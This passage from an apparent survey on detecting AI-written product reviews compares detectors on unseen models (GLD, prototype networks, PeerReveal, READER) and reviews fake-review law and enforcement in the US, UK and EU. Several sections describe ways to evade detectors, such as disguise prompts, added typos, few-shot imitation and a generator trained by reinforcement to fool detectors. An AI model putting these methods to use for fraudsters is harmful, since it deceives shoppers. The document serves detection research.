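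The COLING classifier had low miss rates, but it also wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) in its own contest's test set. A detector that flags nearly everything will rarely miss text from a new chatbot. The classifier trained on PAN wrongly flagged 6% of human texts in its own test set, so its results are more informative about the generators.

The drop from 91% to 67% in Sem-Detect is partly due to its use of three classes. The detector tended to label uncertain cases as human writing polished by a language model, so a detector with only two classes, human and AI, might have caught many of these reviews. Its precision on reviews it labelled entirely AI-written rose from 93% to 97%. On a shopping site, however, labelling AI-written reviews as polished human writing would be a serious mistake, because a review made up by a fraudster's chatbot would get the same label as one from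 an honest buyer who had used a chatbot to fix the grammar.

How much two models differ is also a poor guide to whether a detector trained on one will miss text from the other. Baidya and colleagues used DeBERTa's numerical representations of text to measure how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's. The closest answers, from two sizes of Qwen2.5, tended to cause the larger losses in detection performance, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. This would make sense if similarity to human writing matters more than distance from ChatGPT. A small change toward human writing could then be enough to get past the detector, while a model that writes very differently from ChatGPT could be even easier to tell from a person.

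GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and none of the unseen models in the table came out after mid-2026. Results vary so much among these three that the better ones may not carry over to newer chatbots.

### Human writing from a new source

Several of the worst results come from detectors wrongly flagging human text. Schäfer and colleagues also trained detectors on RAID and tested them on their Google reviews, where six newer chatbots had written the machine text. The detector trained on RAID's film reviews caught between 65% and 88% of each chatbot's reviews, a moderate loss if only machine-written reviews are counted, but it also flagged 56% of the genuine ones. The detector trained on Reddit posts flagged 82% of the genuine reviews, and the one trained on news labelled every review as machine-written.

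Schäfer and colleagues suspect the cause is the imbalance in RAID, which gives a detector few human texts to learn from. They gave the human texts extra weight in training, but this doesn't add variety. A detector trained on only a narrow range of human writing has little basis for recognising a hurried Google review as human.

Baidya and colleagues' DeBERTa classifier failed in the same way. They trained it on HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, and tested it on ELI5, which pairs human answers from the Reddit community "explain like I'm five" with answers by a language model. The classifier gave machine-written answers an average score close to 1 in both collections. Its average score for human answers, which should be near 0, was 0.22 in HC3 and 0.85 in ELI5.

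Although they describe this as a failure across domains, 16,153 of the 23,363 questions in HC3 come from the same Reddit community, so the subject and kind of writer mostly stayed the same. The failure may come from differences in how the two collections were put together, such as spacing or punctuation, which would fit the evidence that classifiers rely heavily on formatting. A shop could cause the same problem by changing its review form, even if the same people write the reviews.

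When Baidya and colleagues tested DeBERTa on ELI5 text from the five unseen models, its AUC was between 0.499 and 0.607, close to chance. Its AUC on the full ELI5 test set, with Mistral-7B as the generator, had been 0.876. It is unclear why the two results differ so much. ELECTRA, another relative of BERT that they had trained on the same data, still scored between 0.910 and 0.968 on the same five models.

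A detector with a high AUC can also misclassify a lot of human text. RoBERTa's AUC on ELI5 was 0.974, so it still ranked machine answers above human ones nearly all the time. But its average score for human answers had risen from 0.06 to 0.41, and its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 80%. Raising the threshold would correct much of this error without retraining, and an established review site could use its own older reviews to set the new threshold. A higher threshold would do little for base models, because the detector already scores their text as human.

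### Prompts and rewriting

Reusing prompts can make reviews from an unseen model resemble the training reviews. Schäfer and colleagues used the same 50 prompt templates for the training reviews and for the reviews by Phi-4, Grok 4 and Qwen3. One template asks for phrases such as "It made me feel..." and "Can you imagine how it feels to...?" Any chatbot that follows instructions well will produce such wording, and a detector can learn to recognize it without learning anything about the chatbot. The scores above 99% on unseen models are therefore good evidence that the detector works on new chatbots given the same prompts, but much weaker evidence that it works when fraudsters write their own.

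Recall fell only slightly, from 67% to 65%, when Duarte and colleagues tested their detector on new prompts as well as new models. The new prompts used different review formats and five reviewer personalities, such as "concise and critical" or "encouraging and supportive". Their detector looks partly at which points a review makes, and these may depend less on the prompt than the wording does.

Asking a chatbot to disguise its own writing has a larger effect. Schäfer and colleagues had a chatbot write some Google reviews from a prompt alone. For others, they asked it twice more to make the review sound human, including by adding spelling mistakes. For the rest, software swapped words and added typing errors after the chatbot had finished. The detector trained on RAID's film reviews, with no examples from this collection, caught about 95% of the unaltered reviews, 81% of those the chatbot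 had disguised and 53% of those altered by software, on the one-class reading. It also flagged 56% of genuine reviews, so it could no longer tell the software-altered ones from human writing.

The detector trained on Schäfer and colleagues' own collection caught more than 99.9% of all three kinds, but its training data included all three. The two results suggest that a disguise works mainly against detectors that weren't trained on it. Xia and colleagues similarly found that imitation from three examples defeated detectors trained on plainer prompts. A fraudster can easily combine the two methods by pasting a few genuine reviews into the prompt and asking for mistakes.

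### Length

Length often changes along with the prompt. In the collection that Xia and colleagues built, the bare prompt stated a target length and the three-example prompt did not. They show Llama's reviews of the same television antenna under both prompts. The bare prompt asked for 859 characters but produced about 50 words, while the three-example prompt produced about 210 words, including a list of pros and cons. Some of the loss they attribute to prompts could therefore be due to length.

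A trained classifier can still work well when review length changes, if the prompts stay the same. Schäfer and colleagues trained theirs on reviews of 100 to 300 words. On reviews of 20 to 100 words by the three unseen models, F1 was 99.4% for Google reviews and 99.6% for health apps, compared with 99.94% and 100% for longer ones. The detector missed 2.8% of Qwen3's short Google reviews, up from about 0.2% of its longer ones. Predictability scores would do far worse on texts this short, so the classifier must have found stronger cues, and the shared phrases in the prompts are a likely source.

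Length may also have made the original test easier. On average, the machine reviews contained 42 more distinct words and 21 more punctuation marks than the human ones, which suggests they were longer.

In the contest data, however, the texts that the COLING classifier got wrong were shorter on average than those it got right, for both machine and human writing. The machine texts it flagged averaged 243 words, and those it missed averaged 177. The human texts it cleared averaged 421 words, and those it wrongly flagged averaged 221. The most common length among the wrongly flagged human texts was 34 words, which is an ordinary length for a review.

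Layout accounts for some of this. The number of paragraphs was the classifier's most important feature. Half of the human texts it cleared had 17 or more paragraphs, while at least half of those it wrongly flagged had only one. Most reviews are a single paragraph, so this classifier would probably flag a large share of honest customers' reviews, whichever chatbots the fraudsters used. The researchers recommend a minimum text length or features that adjust for length. On a shopping site, a minimum length would leave many reviews unchecked, and a fraudster could stay below it by asking the chatbot for two sentences.

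## Detectors designed for unseen language models

Some researchers build detectors that depend less on which language models produced the training data. They train the detector to ignore differences between language models, design it to learn from a few examples, train it against a generator that learns to evade it, or use a language model to judge the text.

### Ignoring the differences between models

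Suppose a classifier is trained on reviews by two chatbots. Both overuse "highly recommend", and each also overuses a phrase that the other doesn't. All three phrases help on the training data, but only the shared one is likely to help with a third chatbot. Ordinary training does not favor the shared phrase over the other two.

EAGLE, a detector from 2024, adds a second network that uses the detector's internal representation of each text to predict which model wrote it. The detector learns to make this second network fail while still separating machine text from human text. DATeD, also from 2024, applies the same method to domains, so its second network predicts whether a text is, say, news or a review.

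In *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*, Mao, Wei and colleagues present GLD (general LLM detector), which measures the differences directly. It uses DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, to turn a text into 768 numbers, then compares them with a memory bank for each "author" in the training data, meaning either people in general or one language model. To fill a bank, the researchers sort that author's texts into ten clusters and store the average of each. The bank for people might then have one entry close to terse complaints and another close to long holiday stories.

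For each text, GLD weights the ten entries in a bank by how well they match the text and blends them into a summary of that author. It does this for every bank, then blends the summaries in the same way, so a text that resembles Llama's writing gets a result dominated by Llama's summary. During training, only the true author's bank changes:

new entry = (1 − *βa*) × old entry + *βa* × summary

where *a* is the weight of the entry and *β* sets the size of the step. After training the banks stay fixed, so GLD doesn't need to know who wrote a new text. A second set of banks, one for each domain, works the same way. GLD joins the author and domain results to the original 768 numbers and passes everything to a classifier.

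Training also penalises distance between groups of texts. GLD gives two texts a similarity of 1 if their numbers are identical, and a similarity close to 0 if the numbers are far apart. The distance between two groups is the average similarity within the first, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between them, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the groups are thoroughly mixed, the distance is 0.

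GLD minimises the usual classification loss together with two such distances. The first is the largest distance between human texts from any two domains, and the second is the largest between machine texts from any two combinations of model and domain. If this works, GPT-4o's reviews and Llama's news articles end up close to each other and far from human-written text.

### What the error bound covers

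The two penalties come from a theorem. For any *η* between 0 and 1, with probability at least (1 − *η*)², the error on unseen models and domains is at most

training error + ½ × *D*(human) + ½ × *D*(machine) + *C*

The training error is a weighted average over the training sets, and the two *D* terms are the largest distances that the penalties target. But the theorem defines distance differently from the training software. In the theorem, the distance between two groups is twice the difference between the shares of each group flagged by the classifier that best separates them, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

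The bound that Kristanto and colleagues used contains the distance between familiar and new text, which nobody can measure before the new text exists. Mao and colleagues put measurable distances between training sets in the main part of their bound, but the unmeasurable distance remains in *C*, which they call a small constant. Their proof shows that *C* includes half of *γ*, the distance between the new data and the closest mixture of the training sets. It also includes the lowest error that any single classifier could reach on both.

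Suppose a classifier's only feature is one stock phrase, which appears in 40% of model A's reviews and 30% of model C's. Leaving human reviews aside, the distance between A and C is 2 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.2. A new model that uses the phrase in 35% of its reviews matches an equal mixture of A and C, so *γ* is 0. If the training data stay the same but the new model uses the phrase in only 3% of its reviews, the closest mixture is C alone, and *γ* is 2 × (0.30 − 0.03) = 0.54.

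The bound therefore assumes that a new generator writes roughly like a blend of the known ones. That is plausible for the next chatbot when the training data come from several chatbots, but much less so for a base model or a chatbot that imitates genuine reviews. The penalties could even make detection worse, because a detector that discards a cue found in only one known model can't use it against a new model that shares it.

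The last part of *C* allows for the limited number of training texts:

4 × √((*v* ln(2*N*) + ln(2/*η*)) / *N*)

where *N* is the number of texts in the smallest group and *v* measures how flexible the classifier is. The experiments used 500 texts per model and domain. With *N* = 500 and *η* = 0.05, this part is 0.58 for *v* = 1 and reaches 1.0 for *v* = 4. Errors can't exceed 1, and *v* is vastly higher than 4 for a neural network, so the theorem gives no actual guarantee for GLD. It helps explain the choice of penalties, but only experiments can show whether they work.

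### Holding out a model and a domain

Mao and colleagues collected 1,500 human texts from each of five domains: news, Yelp reviews, stories, Wikipedia articles and answers to questions. GPT-4o, Command-R, Llama 3.1, OPT and GPT-NeoX each wrote 500 texts per domain by continuing the first 30 words of a human text. In each test, the researchers trained detectors on four models and four domains, then tested them on the remaining model and domain. The table gives averages over all 25 combinations.

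| Detector | AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GLD | 0.888 | 0.085 |
| GLD without memory banks | 0.861 | 0.100 |
| GLD without distance penalties | 0.858 | 0.113 |
| EAGLE | 0.840 | 0.147 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.834 | 0.200 |
| DATeD | 0.821 | 0.167 |
| Classifier on hand-defined features | 0.771 | 0.138 |
| DetectLLM (predictability) | 0.731 | 0.133 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 0.632 | 0.363 |
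| DetectGPT (predictability) | 0.561 | 0.115 |

GLD did best, with an average AUC above 0.8 for each of the five generators. EAGLE and DATeD, which use the same DistilRoBERTa core, performed almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which the researchers used unchanged. Two of the generators, OPT and GPT-NeoX, are older base models, which may have helped the GPT-2 detector.

Both of GLD's penalties improved detection. Removing the penalty on machine text lowered AUC to 0.867, and removing the one on human text lowered it to 0.863. Making human writing from different domains look alike therefore helped at least as much as making different models' writing look alike. Because every test changed the model and the domain together, the table doesn't show how well GLD would detect text from a new model in a familiar domain.

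The comparison with predictability scores is hard to interpret. GPT-NeoX was the scoring model throughout, so in a fifth of the tests it scored its own text. Fast-DetectGPT's standard deviation is so large that its AUC must have fallen below 0.5 on some combinations, meaning it tended to rank human texts as more machine-like than generated ones. Bao and colleagues had found an average AUC of 0.96 for it on models other than the scoring model. Short texts may explain part of the gap, since the story collection contains only five-sentence stories.

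Even GLD's AUC of 0.888 would be low for a shop. Under the normal model used earlier to show the effect of length, a detector with that AUC would catch about 27% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

The researchers also ran a case study on reviews, training GLD on all 20,000 texts and having Gemini 2.0 Pro, which had produced none of the training texts, continue the first 30 words of 1,000 Yelp reviews. GLD had a higher AUC and F1 than EAGLE, DetectLLM and the hand-defined features. Giving Gemini the first 20 or 40 words instead made no significant difference.

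In the case study, Gemini continued the opening of a real customer's review, which supplied the subject, the tone and often the concrete details. Fraudsters usually start from a product and a star rating instead. Many reviews are also too short to continue in this way. Meng and colleagues found an average length of 30 words in a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, so an opening as long as those given to Gemini would take up a typical review entirely. The case study shows that GLD can recognise Gemini's continuations, but reviews that Gemini wrote from a seller's instructions could be easier or harder to detect.

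### Adding a new model from a few examples

Once a new chatbot becomes popular, a shop can write some reviews with it. An ordinary classifier would need many of these and another round of training, but a prototypical network needs only a handful. It turns each example into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each class. The average is the class's prototype, and the network assigns a new review to the class with the nearest one. The probability of class *k* is

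e^(−*d*ₖ) / (sum of e^(−*d*) over all classes)

where *d* is the squared distance from the review to a prototype.

Suppose the network represents each review as two numbers. The prototype for human reviews is at (0, 0) and the one for model A is at (4, 0). A review at (1, 2.5) has a squared distance of 7.25 from the human prototype and 15.25 from A's, so the network classifies it as human. The shop then has model B write five reviews, and their average, (1, 3), becomes B's prototype. The review at (1, 2.5) has a squared distance of 0.25 from this prototype, so the unchanged network now assigns it to B with a probability of 99.9%.

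Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, apply this method to product reviews. Their detector, ProtoFewRoBERTa, uses RoBERTa to represent reviews as numbers and learns from a few labelled examples per class, with people as one class and each language model as its own class. Earlier collections covered only a few domains and categories of language model, so they also built DetectAIRev, a benchmark with human reviews from diverse domains and AI reviews from several model categories. They report that ProtoFewRoBERTa outperformed existing detectors on DetectAIRev and another public benchmark.

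Once a detector has even five examples from a model, that model is no longer an unseen generator, but the shop has to know which model to sample. The prompt matters too, since five reviews from the shop's own prompt may be far from those a fraudster gets with a different one. If a base model's prototype landed very close to the human prototype, at (0.4, 0) for example, the detector would start flagging many honest customers.

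A single average can also summarise a varied class poorly, since the average of terse and long-winded human reviews may resemble neither. To address this, *MD-ProTector* uses multiple prototypes and GLD uses ten entries per author. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) takes its numbers from a network trained to represent an author's writing style. These numbers may depend less on the text's subject, so a few kettle reviews from one model could be more useful for recognising its hotel reviews.

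### Training against a generator that tries to evade detection

Researchers can train a generator to produce text that is hard to detect. *PEERREVEAL* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) does this for academic peer reviews. Like Sem-Detect, its detector, PeerReveal, classifies reviews as human, AI-polished or AI-written and compares their claims with those in AI-written reviews. Sem-Detect reduces these comparisons to a few statistics, while PeerReveal passes the individual claims to a neural network.

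The table shows macro-F1 over the three classes for both detectors, before any adversarial training. Both were trained on the same machine-learning reviews. Random guessing would score about 33% on PeerShift, where the classes are equal in size.

| Test set | Sem-Detect | PeerReveal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar models and prompts | 84.1% | 96.0% |
| New models | 71.6% | 93.1% |
| New models and prompts | 69.2% | 88.0% |
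| PeerShift, machine-learning papers | 34.4% | 48.1% |

Li and colleagues designed PeerShift to be a difficult test set. A search program combined instructions such as selecting a result, weighing other explanations for it and then forming a judgement. It kept the combinations that hid reviews from a panel of detectors without making the reviews worse. PeerReveal's score fell only about 3 points on new models and another 5 on new prompts. It fell far more on reviews written with these combinations, which suggests that detection depends more on how a model is used than on which model it is.

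For adversarial training, the researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough to run locally. It wrote four reviews of each paper, and four frozen detectors scored how well each review evaded them. The combined score was

(sum of weight × √evasion)²

The weights were 0.40 for PeerReveal, 0.30 for Sem-Detect and 0.15 for each of the other two. A review that completely fools PeerReveal and Sem-Detect but neither of the others scores 0.7², or 0.49, while one with an evasion score of 0.7 against all four scores 0.7. The formula therefore favours reviews that are hard for every kind of detector to catch. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, then made Qwen more likely to write the reviews that scored above their group's average, provided they met standards for format, length and quality.

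The researchers added 8,464 adversarial reviews, some of which were rewritten human reviews, to 36,152 ordinary reviews and continued training PeerReveal on the combined set. Its macro-F1 on PeerShift, a set of 5,430 reviews from three fields, rose from 70.5% to 82.4%. Training on the same data raised RoBERTa's macro-F1 from 59.0% to 73.0%, so the benefit doesn't depend on PeerReveal's design. At a false positive rate of 1%, the retrained RoBERTa caught 73% of the fully AI-written reviews and PeerReveal caught 61%, although PeerReveal had the higher AUC.

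The gain on PeerShift is probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the final version of the model using development data made with the same production methods as PeerShift. On two benchmarks from other research groups, adversarial training raised PeerReveal's macro-F1 by only 4.9 and 2.3 points. However, the adversarially trained detector caught all 35 reviews by two public reviewing systems, Google Deep Review and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, up from 29 before.

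The final PeerReveal missed 49% of the trained generators' reviews when its threshold was set to flag 5% of human reviews, and 72% when it was set to flag 1%. The researchers ran only one round, and further rounds would alternate between retraining the generators and retraining the detector.

A shop could copy the adversarial training more easily than the comparison of claims, because honest product reviews often make the same claims. Two experts who read a paper often notice different problems, but two buyers of a kettle will both write that it boils fast. A short review may make only that claim, which a chatbot would also make.

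### Asking a chatbot to judge

A prompted chatbot needs no training examples and can judge text from any model. In a study by Meng and colleagues, human participants did no better than guessing on 50 reviews, and the researchers gave the same reviews to seven chatbots. Half were genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and OpenAI's o1 had written the rest. The researchers based their prompt for o1 on an analysis of 1,000 real reviews, and asked for a casual tone, varied lengths and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Each chatbot saw the product details and judged every review three times.

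| Judge | Genuine reviews accepted | AI-written reviews caught |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

The paper gives chatbot accuracies between 35.6% and 50.0%. The lowest, for Gemma 3, seems to be its average precision entered in the wrong column, and the shares in the table imply an accuracy of about 43%. Most of the chatbots judged nearly every review to be genuine, and o1 recognised its own reviews in one of 75 attempts. The chatbots seem to have treated length as a sign of authenticity, since they did better on longer genuine reviews and worse on longer AI-written ones. People were more suspicious of reviews with high ratings, which made them better at spotting fakes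 but worse at recognising genuine reviews.

With 50 reviews, a judge who guesses at random will score between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time, so the study is too small to rank the chatbots or show that any of them is worse than chance. All the AI-written reviews came from one model and one elaborate prompt, and all the products were in one category. The result is strong evidence that these chatbots, from early 2025, missed text written to blend in, but it provides little evidence about careless fakes. GPT-4o-mini did much better in the test by Baidya and colleagues, where the machine text wasn't written to pass as human and the measure was AUC, which isn't affected by a judge's general tendency to answer "real".

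### Training a small model to judge

Newer chatbots do somewhat better. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on a mixed sample of 1,200 texts, and accuracy ranged from 53.0% for Qwen3-Max to 73.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. They then trained a much smaller model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for the same task. This model, also called READER, writes a few sentences of reasons followed by a verdict of "human" or "AI".

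To produce training examples, the researchers had GPT-5 judge whether texts were written by humans or AI and explain its verdicts. It was right 72% of the time. One text it wrongly called human was a restaurant review that ended with an obvious chatbot slip, a request for the customer to say more about the staff, which GPT-5 took as a sign of natural conversation. The researchers trained the small model to imitate 19,684 explanations with correct verdicts, which brought its accuracy to 81.2%. They then applied GRPO to 77,103 more texts that had labels but no explanations, rewarding the model according to its answers, and accuracy rose to 95.3%.

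Most of the improvement seems to come from the training and little from the reasoning, since READER still reached 94.3% when the researchers asked it for a verdict alone. The reasons can also be unreliable evidence. For a short human-written story about a man's holiday in Florida, READER's explanation listed the very simple sentences as typical of casual human writing, while GPT-5.2's listed them as a sign of AI. A moderator who read either explanation alone might find it convincing.

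Su and colleagues tested READER on Yelp text, half written by humans and half by three unseen language models that continued the openings of real reviews. The table compares READER's accuracy with that of Binoculars, which uses a pair of related models to score how predictable a text is.

| Generator | READER | Binoculars with Gemma 2 | Binoculars with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3% | 91.3% | 63.7% |
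| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.3% | 92.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 94.0% | 75.3% |

Binoculars had an unfair advantage because the researchers set its threshold using the test's correct labels. Even so, it beat READER on two of the three generators, and only when they chose the right scoring model. READER needs neither a threshold nor a scoring model. But it was trained on Yelp reviews and on text from other Gemini, Claude and GPT models, so the three generators were new models from families it had already seen.

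In a tougher test, Grok 4.1, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Medium 3 and Mercury 2 rewrote human texts from new domains. All four models came from new families, and Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which doesn't write one token after another. READER's accuracy was between 92% and 97% on consumer complaints, the domain closest to reviews. On emails it was between 85.0% and 85.3% for all four models. The human emails were the same each time, so READER most likely caught nearly all the machine emails and wrongly flagged about 30% of the human ones.

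On its own test set, READER caught 95.5% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 5.0% of human-written ones. At those rates, if one review in ten were machine-written, only 68% of its flags would be correct. A shop would have trouble reducing the false flags because READER gives a verdict without a score, so there is no threshold to raise.

### What a new model costs

The approaches differ in how much work they need at the start and how much they need each time a model appears.

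| Approach | Work at the start | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising differences (GLD) | Collect texts with known authors and domains, 20,000 in the study | None if it writes like the known models, otherwise new samples and retraining |
| Prototypes (ProtoFewRoBERTa) | Train the network on several models | Write a few reviews with it and average them |
| Adversarial training (PeerReveal) | Train a generator, then a detector on 44,616 reviews | None if the adversarial examples cover it, otherwise another round |
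| Prompting a chatbot | Write a prompt | None, but the shop pays for every review it checks |
| Training a judge (READER) | Get explanations from a larger model and train on 96,787 texts | None if it writes like the known models, otherwise new samples and retraining |

GLD and READER look cheapest to maintain, but a shop won't automatically know when they stop working. It can check by having each new chatbot write 200 reviews of the shop's products from varied prompts. If the detector catches 180 of them, its recall on such reviews is 90%, give or take about 4 points. This test costs little and shows whether the detector needs retraining. After retraining, the shop should also run the detector on a fresh sample of older human reviews to check that it hasn't started flagging honest customers.

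This only works for models that the shop can name and use. Nobody else can sample from a model that a fraudster has privately fine-tuned on genuine reviews. The tests of GLD and READER included no such model. PeerReveal's adversarial generators are the closest equivalent, but they were rewarded in training for evading detectors, unlike an ordinary seller's model.

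## Machine-written reviews and fake reviews under law and platform rules

Suppose a shop has a detector that flags every review written or edited by any language model, and no others. The shop receives 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are fake. Language models wrote 60 of the fakes and people wrote the other 40. Of the 900 honest reviewers, 90 used a chatbot to polish or translate their text. The detector flags 150 reviews, of which only 60 are fake, and it misses the 40 fakes that people wrote. As a test for fake reviews, it has a precision of 40% and a recall of 60%. Better detection of machine text couldn't raise either number, because this detector already identifies machine text without error.

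Under consumer protection law in the United States, Britain and the European Union, whether a review is fake depends on whether it reflects the reviewer's actual experience. Platforms all forbid fake reviews but differ on whether honest reviewers may use AI.

### What the law forbids

The main US rule on fake reviews is the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect on 21 October 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, issued it. The rule forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience of it was. A business also breaks the rule if it buys such a review of its own products and knew or should have known that the review was false.

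The rule doesn't mention AI. It treats a star rating with no text as a review, so some violations contain no text for a detector to examine. Other violations can involve sincere opinions in the customer's own words. For example, a restaurant that gives a voucher only for five-star reviews breaks the rule even if every diner loved the food.

FTC staff say in published answers that "experience" means what happened when the person used the product. A reviewer who claims to like a kettle but doesn't has misstated an opinion, which this part of the rule doesn't cover. Ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they write in reviews, though someone in the business of selling fakes can. For companies that pay a third party to collect reviews, the staff list as warning signs reviews that come too soon after purchase, arrive in unusual numbers within a short period, or describe the wrong product.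 All of these can occur whether a person or a chatbot wrote the reviews.

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) defines a fake review in its guidance as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". A text can count as a consumer review under the Act even if no consumer wrote it, so the ban covers machine-written fakes without special wording. According to Business Companion, a legal guide for British traders, the ban also covers hidden incentives, the suppression of negative reviews, and services that help traders do any of this.

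The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, bans traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote products. It also bans them from claiming that reviews come from people who bought or used the product unless they take reasonable and proportionate steps to check. A separate EU rule, which took effect in August 2026, requires AI providers to mark their systems' output, but a mark in a review's text doesn't make the review false.

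| | What makes a review fake | Does AI use decide it? | What a site that hosts other people's reviews must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | It misrepresents the reviewer's existence, use of the product or experience | No | Nothing, as long as it only hosts them |
| UK | It isn't based on a genuine experience | No | Take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes |
| EU | It is false | No | Tell shoppers whether and how it checks that reviewers are real customers |

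The last column matters more than the first to a shop choosing a detector. An American retailer that neither writes nor buys reviews has no duty under the rule to screen them. A British retailer does, and it could reasonably use a text detector as one of its steps. But it would struggle to defend a detector as its only step, since a fake review written by a paid human would get past it.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

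By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case was mainly about false earnings claims, and the testimonials at issue came from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company. The FTC then sent ten companies a warning letter. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) warns of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and gives the example of a company that paid its employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family.

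In April 2026, the FTC charged TruHeight, a seller of supplements that supposedly make children taller. It alleged that employees posing as customers had written several thousand five-star reviews on TruHeight's website, and that the company gave free or discounted products in exchange for five-star reviews. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment. Once TruHeight and its two owners pay $750,000, the FTC will suspend the rest because they can't afford the full amount.

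In the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), the US government and the state of Illinois allege that Premium Home Service, a home repair business in Chicago, invented thousands of local repair firms and posted five-star reviews of them. As evidence, they cite a supposed customer, "Lance Smith", who praised 29 of these firms in different cities at around the same time. His reviews repeat phrases such as "highly skilled", and a reply to one of them thanks "James".

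Those reviews read a lot like chatbot text, and a detector might well have flagged them. But in describing them, the government does not allege that a language model wrote them. It relies on other evidence, including that no Lance Smith appears in the company's customer database and that accounts with email addresses at universities in Thailand and Kenya reviewed American repair firms. The company admits that third parties created some reviews that did not come from customers. These are still allegations in a lawsuit, but they would be just as strong if a person had written every review.

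In the largest recent settlement involving reviews, the fashion retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million over allegations that it misled shoppers about shipping times, product reviews and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The settlement forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews. Shein doesn't admit liability, and the sum covers all the allegations, so it doesn't show what Shein would have paid over the reviews alone.

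The British regulator has relied more on checks and letters so far. In July 2025 it checked more than 100 businesses' websites and found that over half might be breaking the new law, according to the law firm BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews*. It wrote to 54 firms, and 90% made changes, according to Taylor Wessing's *The CMA steps up its fight against fake reviews* (2026). In March 2026 it opened five investigations into matters such as inflated star ratings and discounts in exchange for reviews. It can now impose fines directly, as the CMA's *Online reviews and endorsements* explains.

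Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, according to Osborne. The bureau has made no finding against the company.

### The case against an AI review writer

The FTC once acted against AI review writing itself. In 2024, the agency alleged that some subscribers to Rytr's AI writing assistant had used it to produce hundreds or even thousands of reviews. To settle the case, Rytr agreed to a ban on offering any AI service that generates consumer reviews.

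The commission, now under different leadership, reversed itself in December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the original complaint had not shown a violation. Nobody had alleged that any of the generated reviews were false and used to deceive, or that Rytr knew of such use. The commission also considered producing an editable first draft of a review a legitimate use of the tool. The FTC was still threatening companies that misuse reviews. Its template warning letter is dated 22 December, the same date as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

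The reversal was partly political. The commission cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, and two commissioners, including the current chairman, had dissented from the original order. A later commission could again be stricter about AI tools. The test for fake reviews is more stable because it is in a published rule and doesn't depend on the Rytr case.

### What platforms allow and what they count

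The law disregards whether a review was written with AI, but platforms differ on whether to allow it. Amazon and Trustpilot accept AI help with honest reviews, while Yelp doesn't. A detector of AI-written text can therefore identify Yelp violations fairly directly, but on Amazon or Trustpilot its result is only a reason to investigate further.

These differences affect the removal figures that platforms publish. Trustpilot's figure of 7.8 million removals in 2025 is its own count of the reviews it judged fake. If removals doubled the following year, the cause could be more fraud, better detection, or a lower threshold for removal.

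Removal totals from different platforms would be even harder to compare, and a shopper can't use them to tell which site has fewer fakes left. A site that forbids AI text can remove an honest review translated by AI that another site would keep. Totals may also depend on whether a company counts reviews it blocked before publication, and whether it counts spam and abuse along with fakes.

Osborne found that the platforms' policies prohibit fake reviews but that their enforcement has important gaps. Premium Home Service may be an example. According to the complaint, one of the company's invented electricians still appeared in Google search results in October 2025, more than a year and a half after the FTC began asking the company for information.

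### Honest reviews that a chatbot has reworded

An honest review that a buyer translates with a chatbot passes all three legal tests, because the buyer exists, used the product and is describing what happened. But chatbots can also change the content of what they reword. In one published example, a diner wrote that a restaurant had "great food and service every time" during a baseball tournament and called it a good option for "groups and files". ChatGPT corrected "files" to "families", which the diner surely meant, but it also described every visit as fantastic.

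The stronger praise is a change of opinion, which the American rule mostly doesn't restrict. An invented detail, such as the staff remembering the family's names, would be more serious because it would misrepresent the diner's experience, although the diner couldn't be liable for it. The risk is greatest when the chatbot gets only a star rating and has to make up the rest, as in the experiment by Ziv and colleagues in which a platform generated whole reviews from guests' ratings.

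Businesses have less protection when they supply the text of a review. FTC staff say a company shouldn't provide the text of a testimonial (an advertising message in a customer's name) unless it has a reasonable basis for thinking the text matches that customer's experience. Paid reviews also count as testimonials. A hotel that gives paid reviewers a ready-made paragraph praising its pool would be taking a risk, because some of them may never have used it.

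### Genuine reviews that someone else posts

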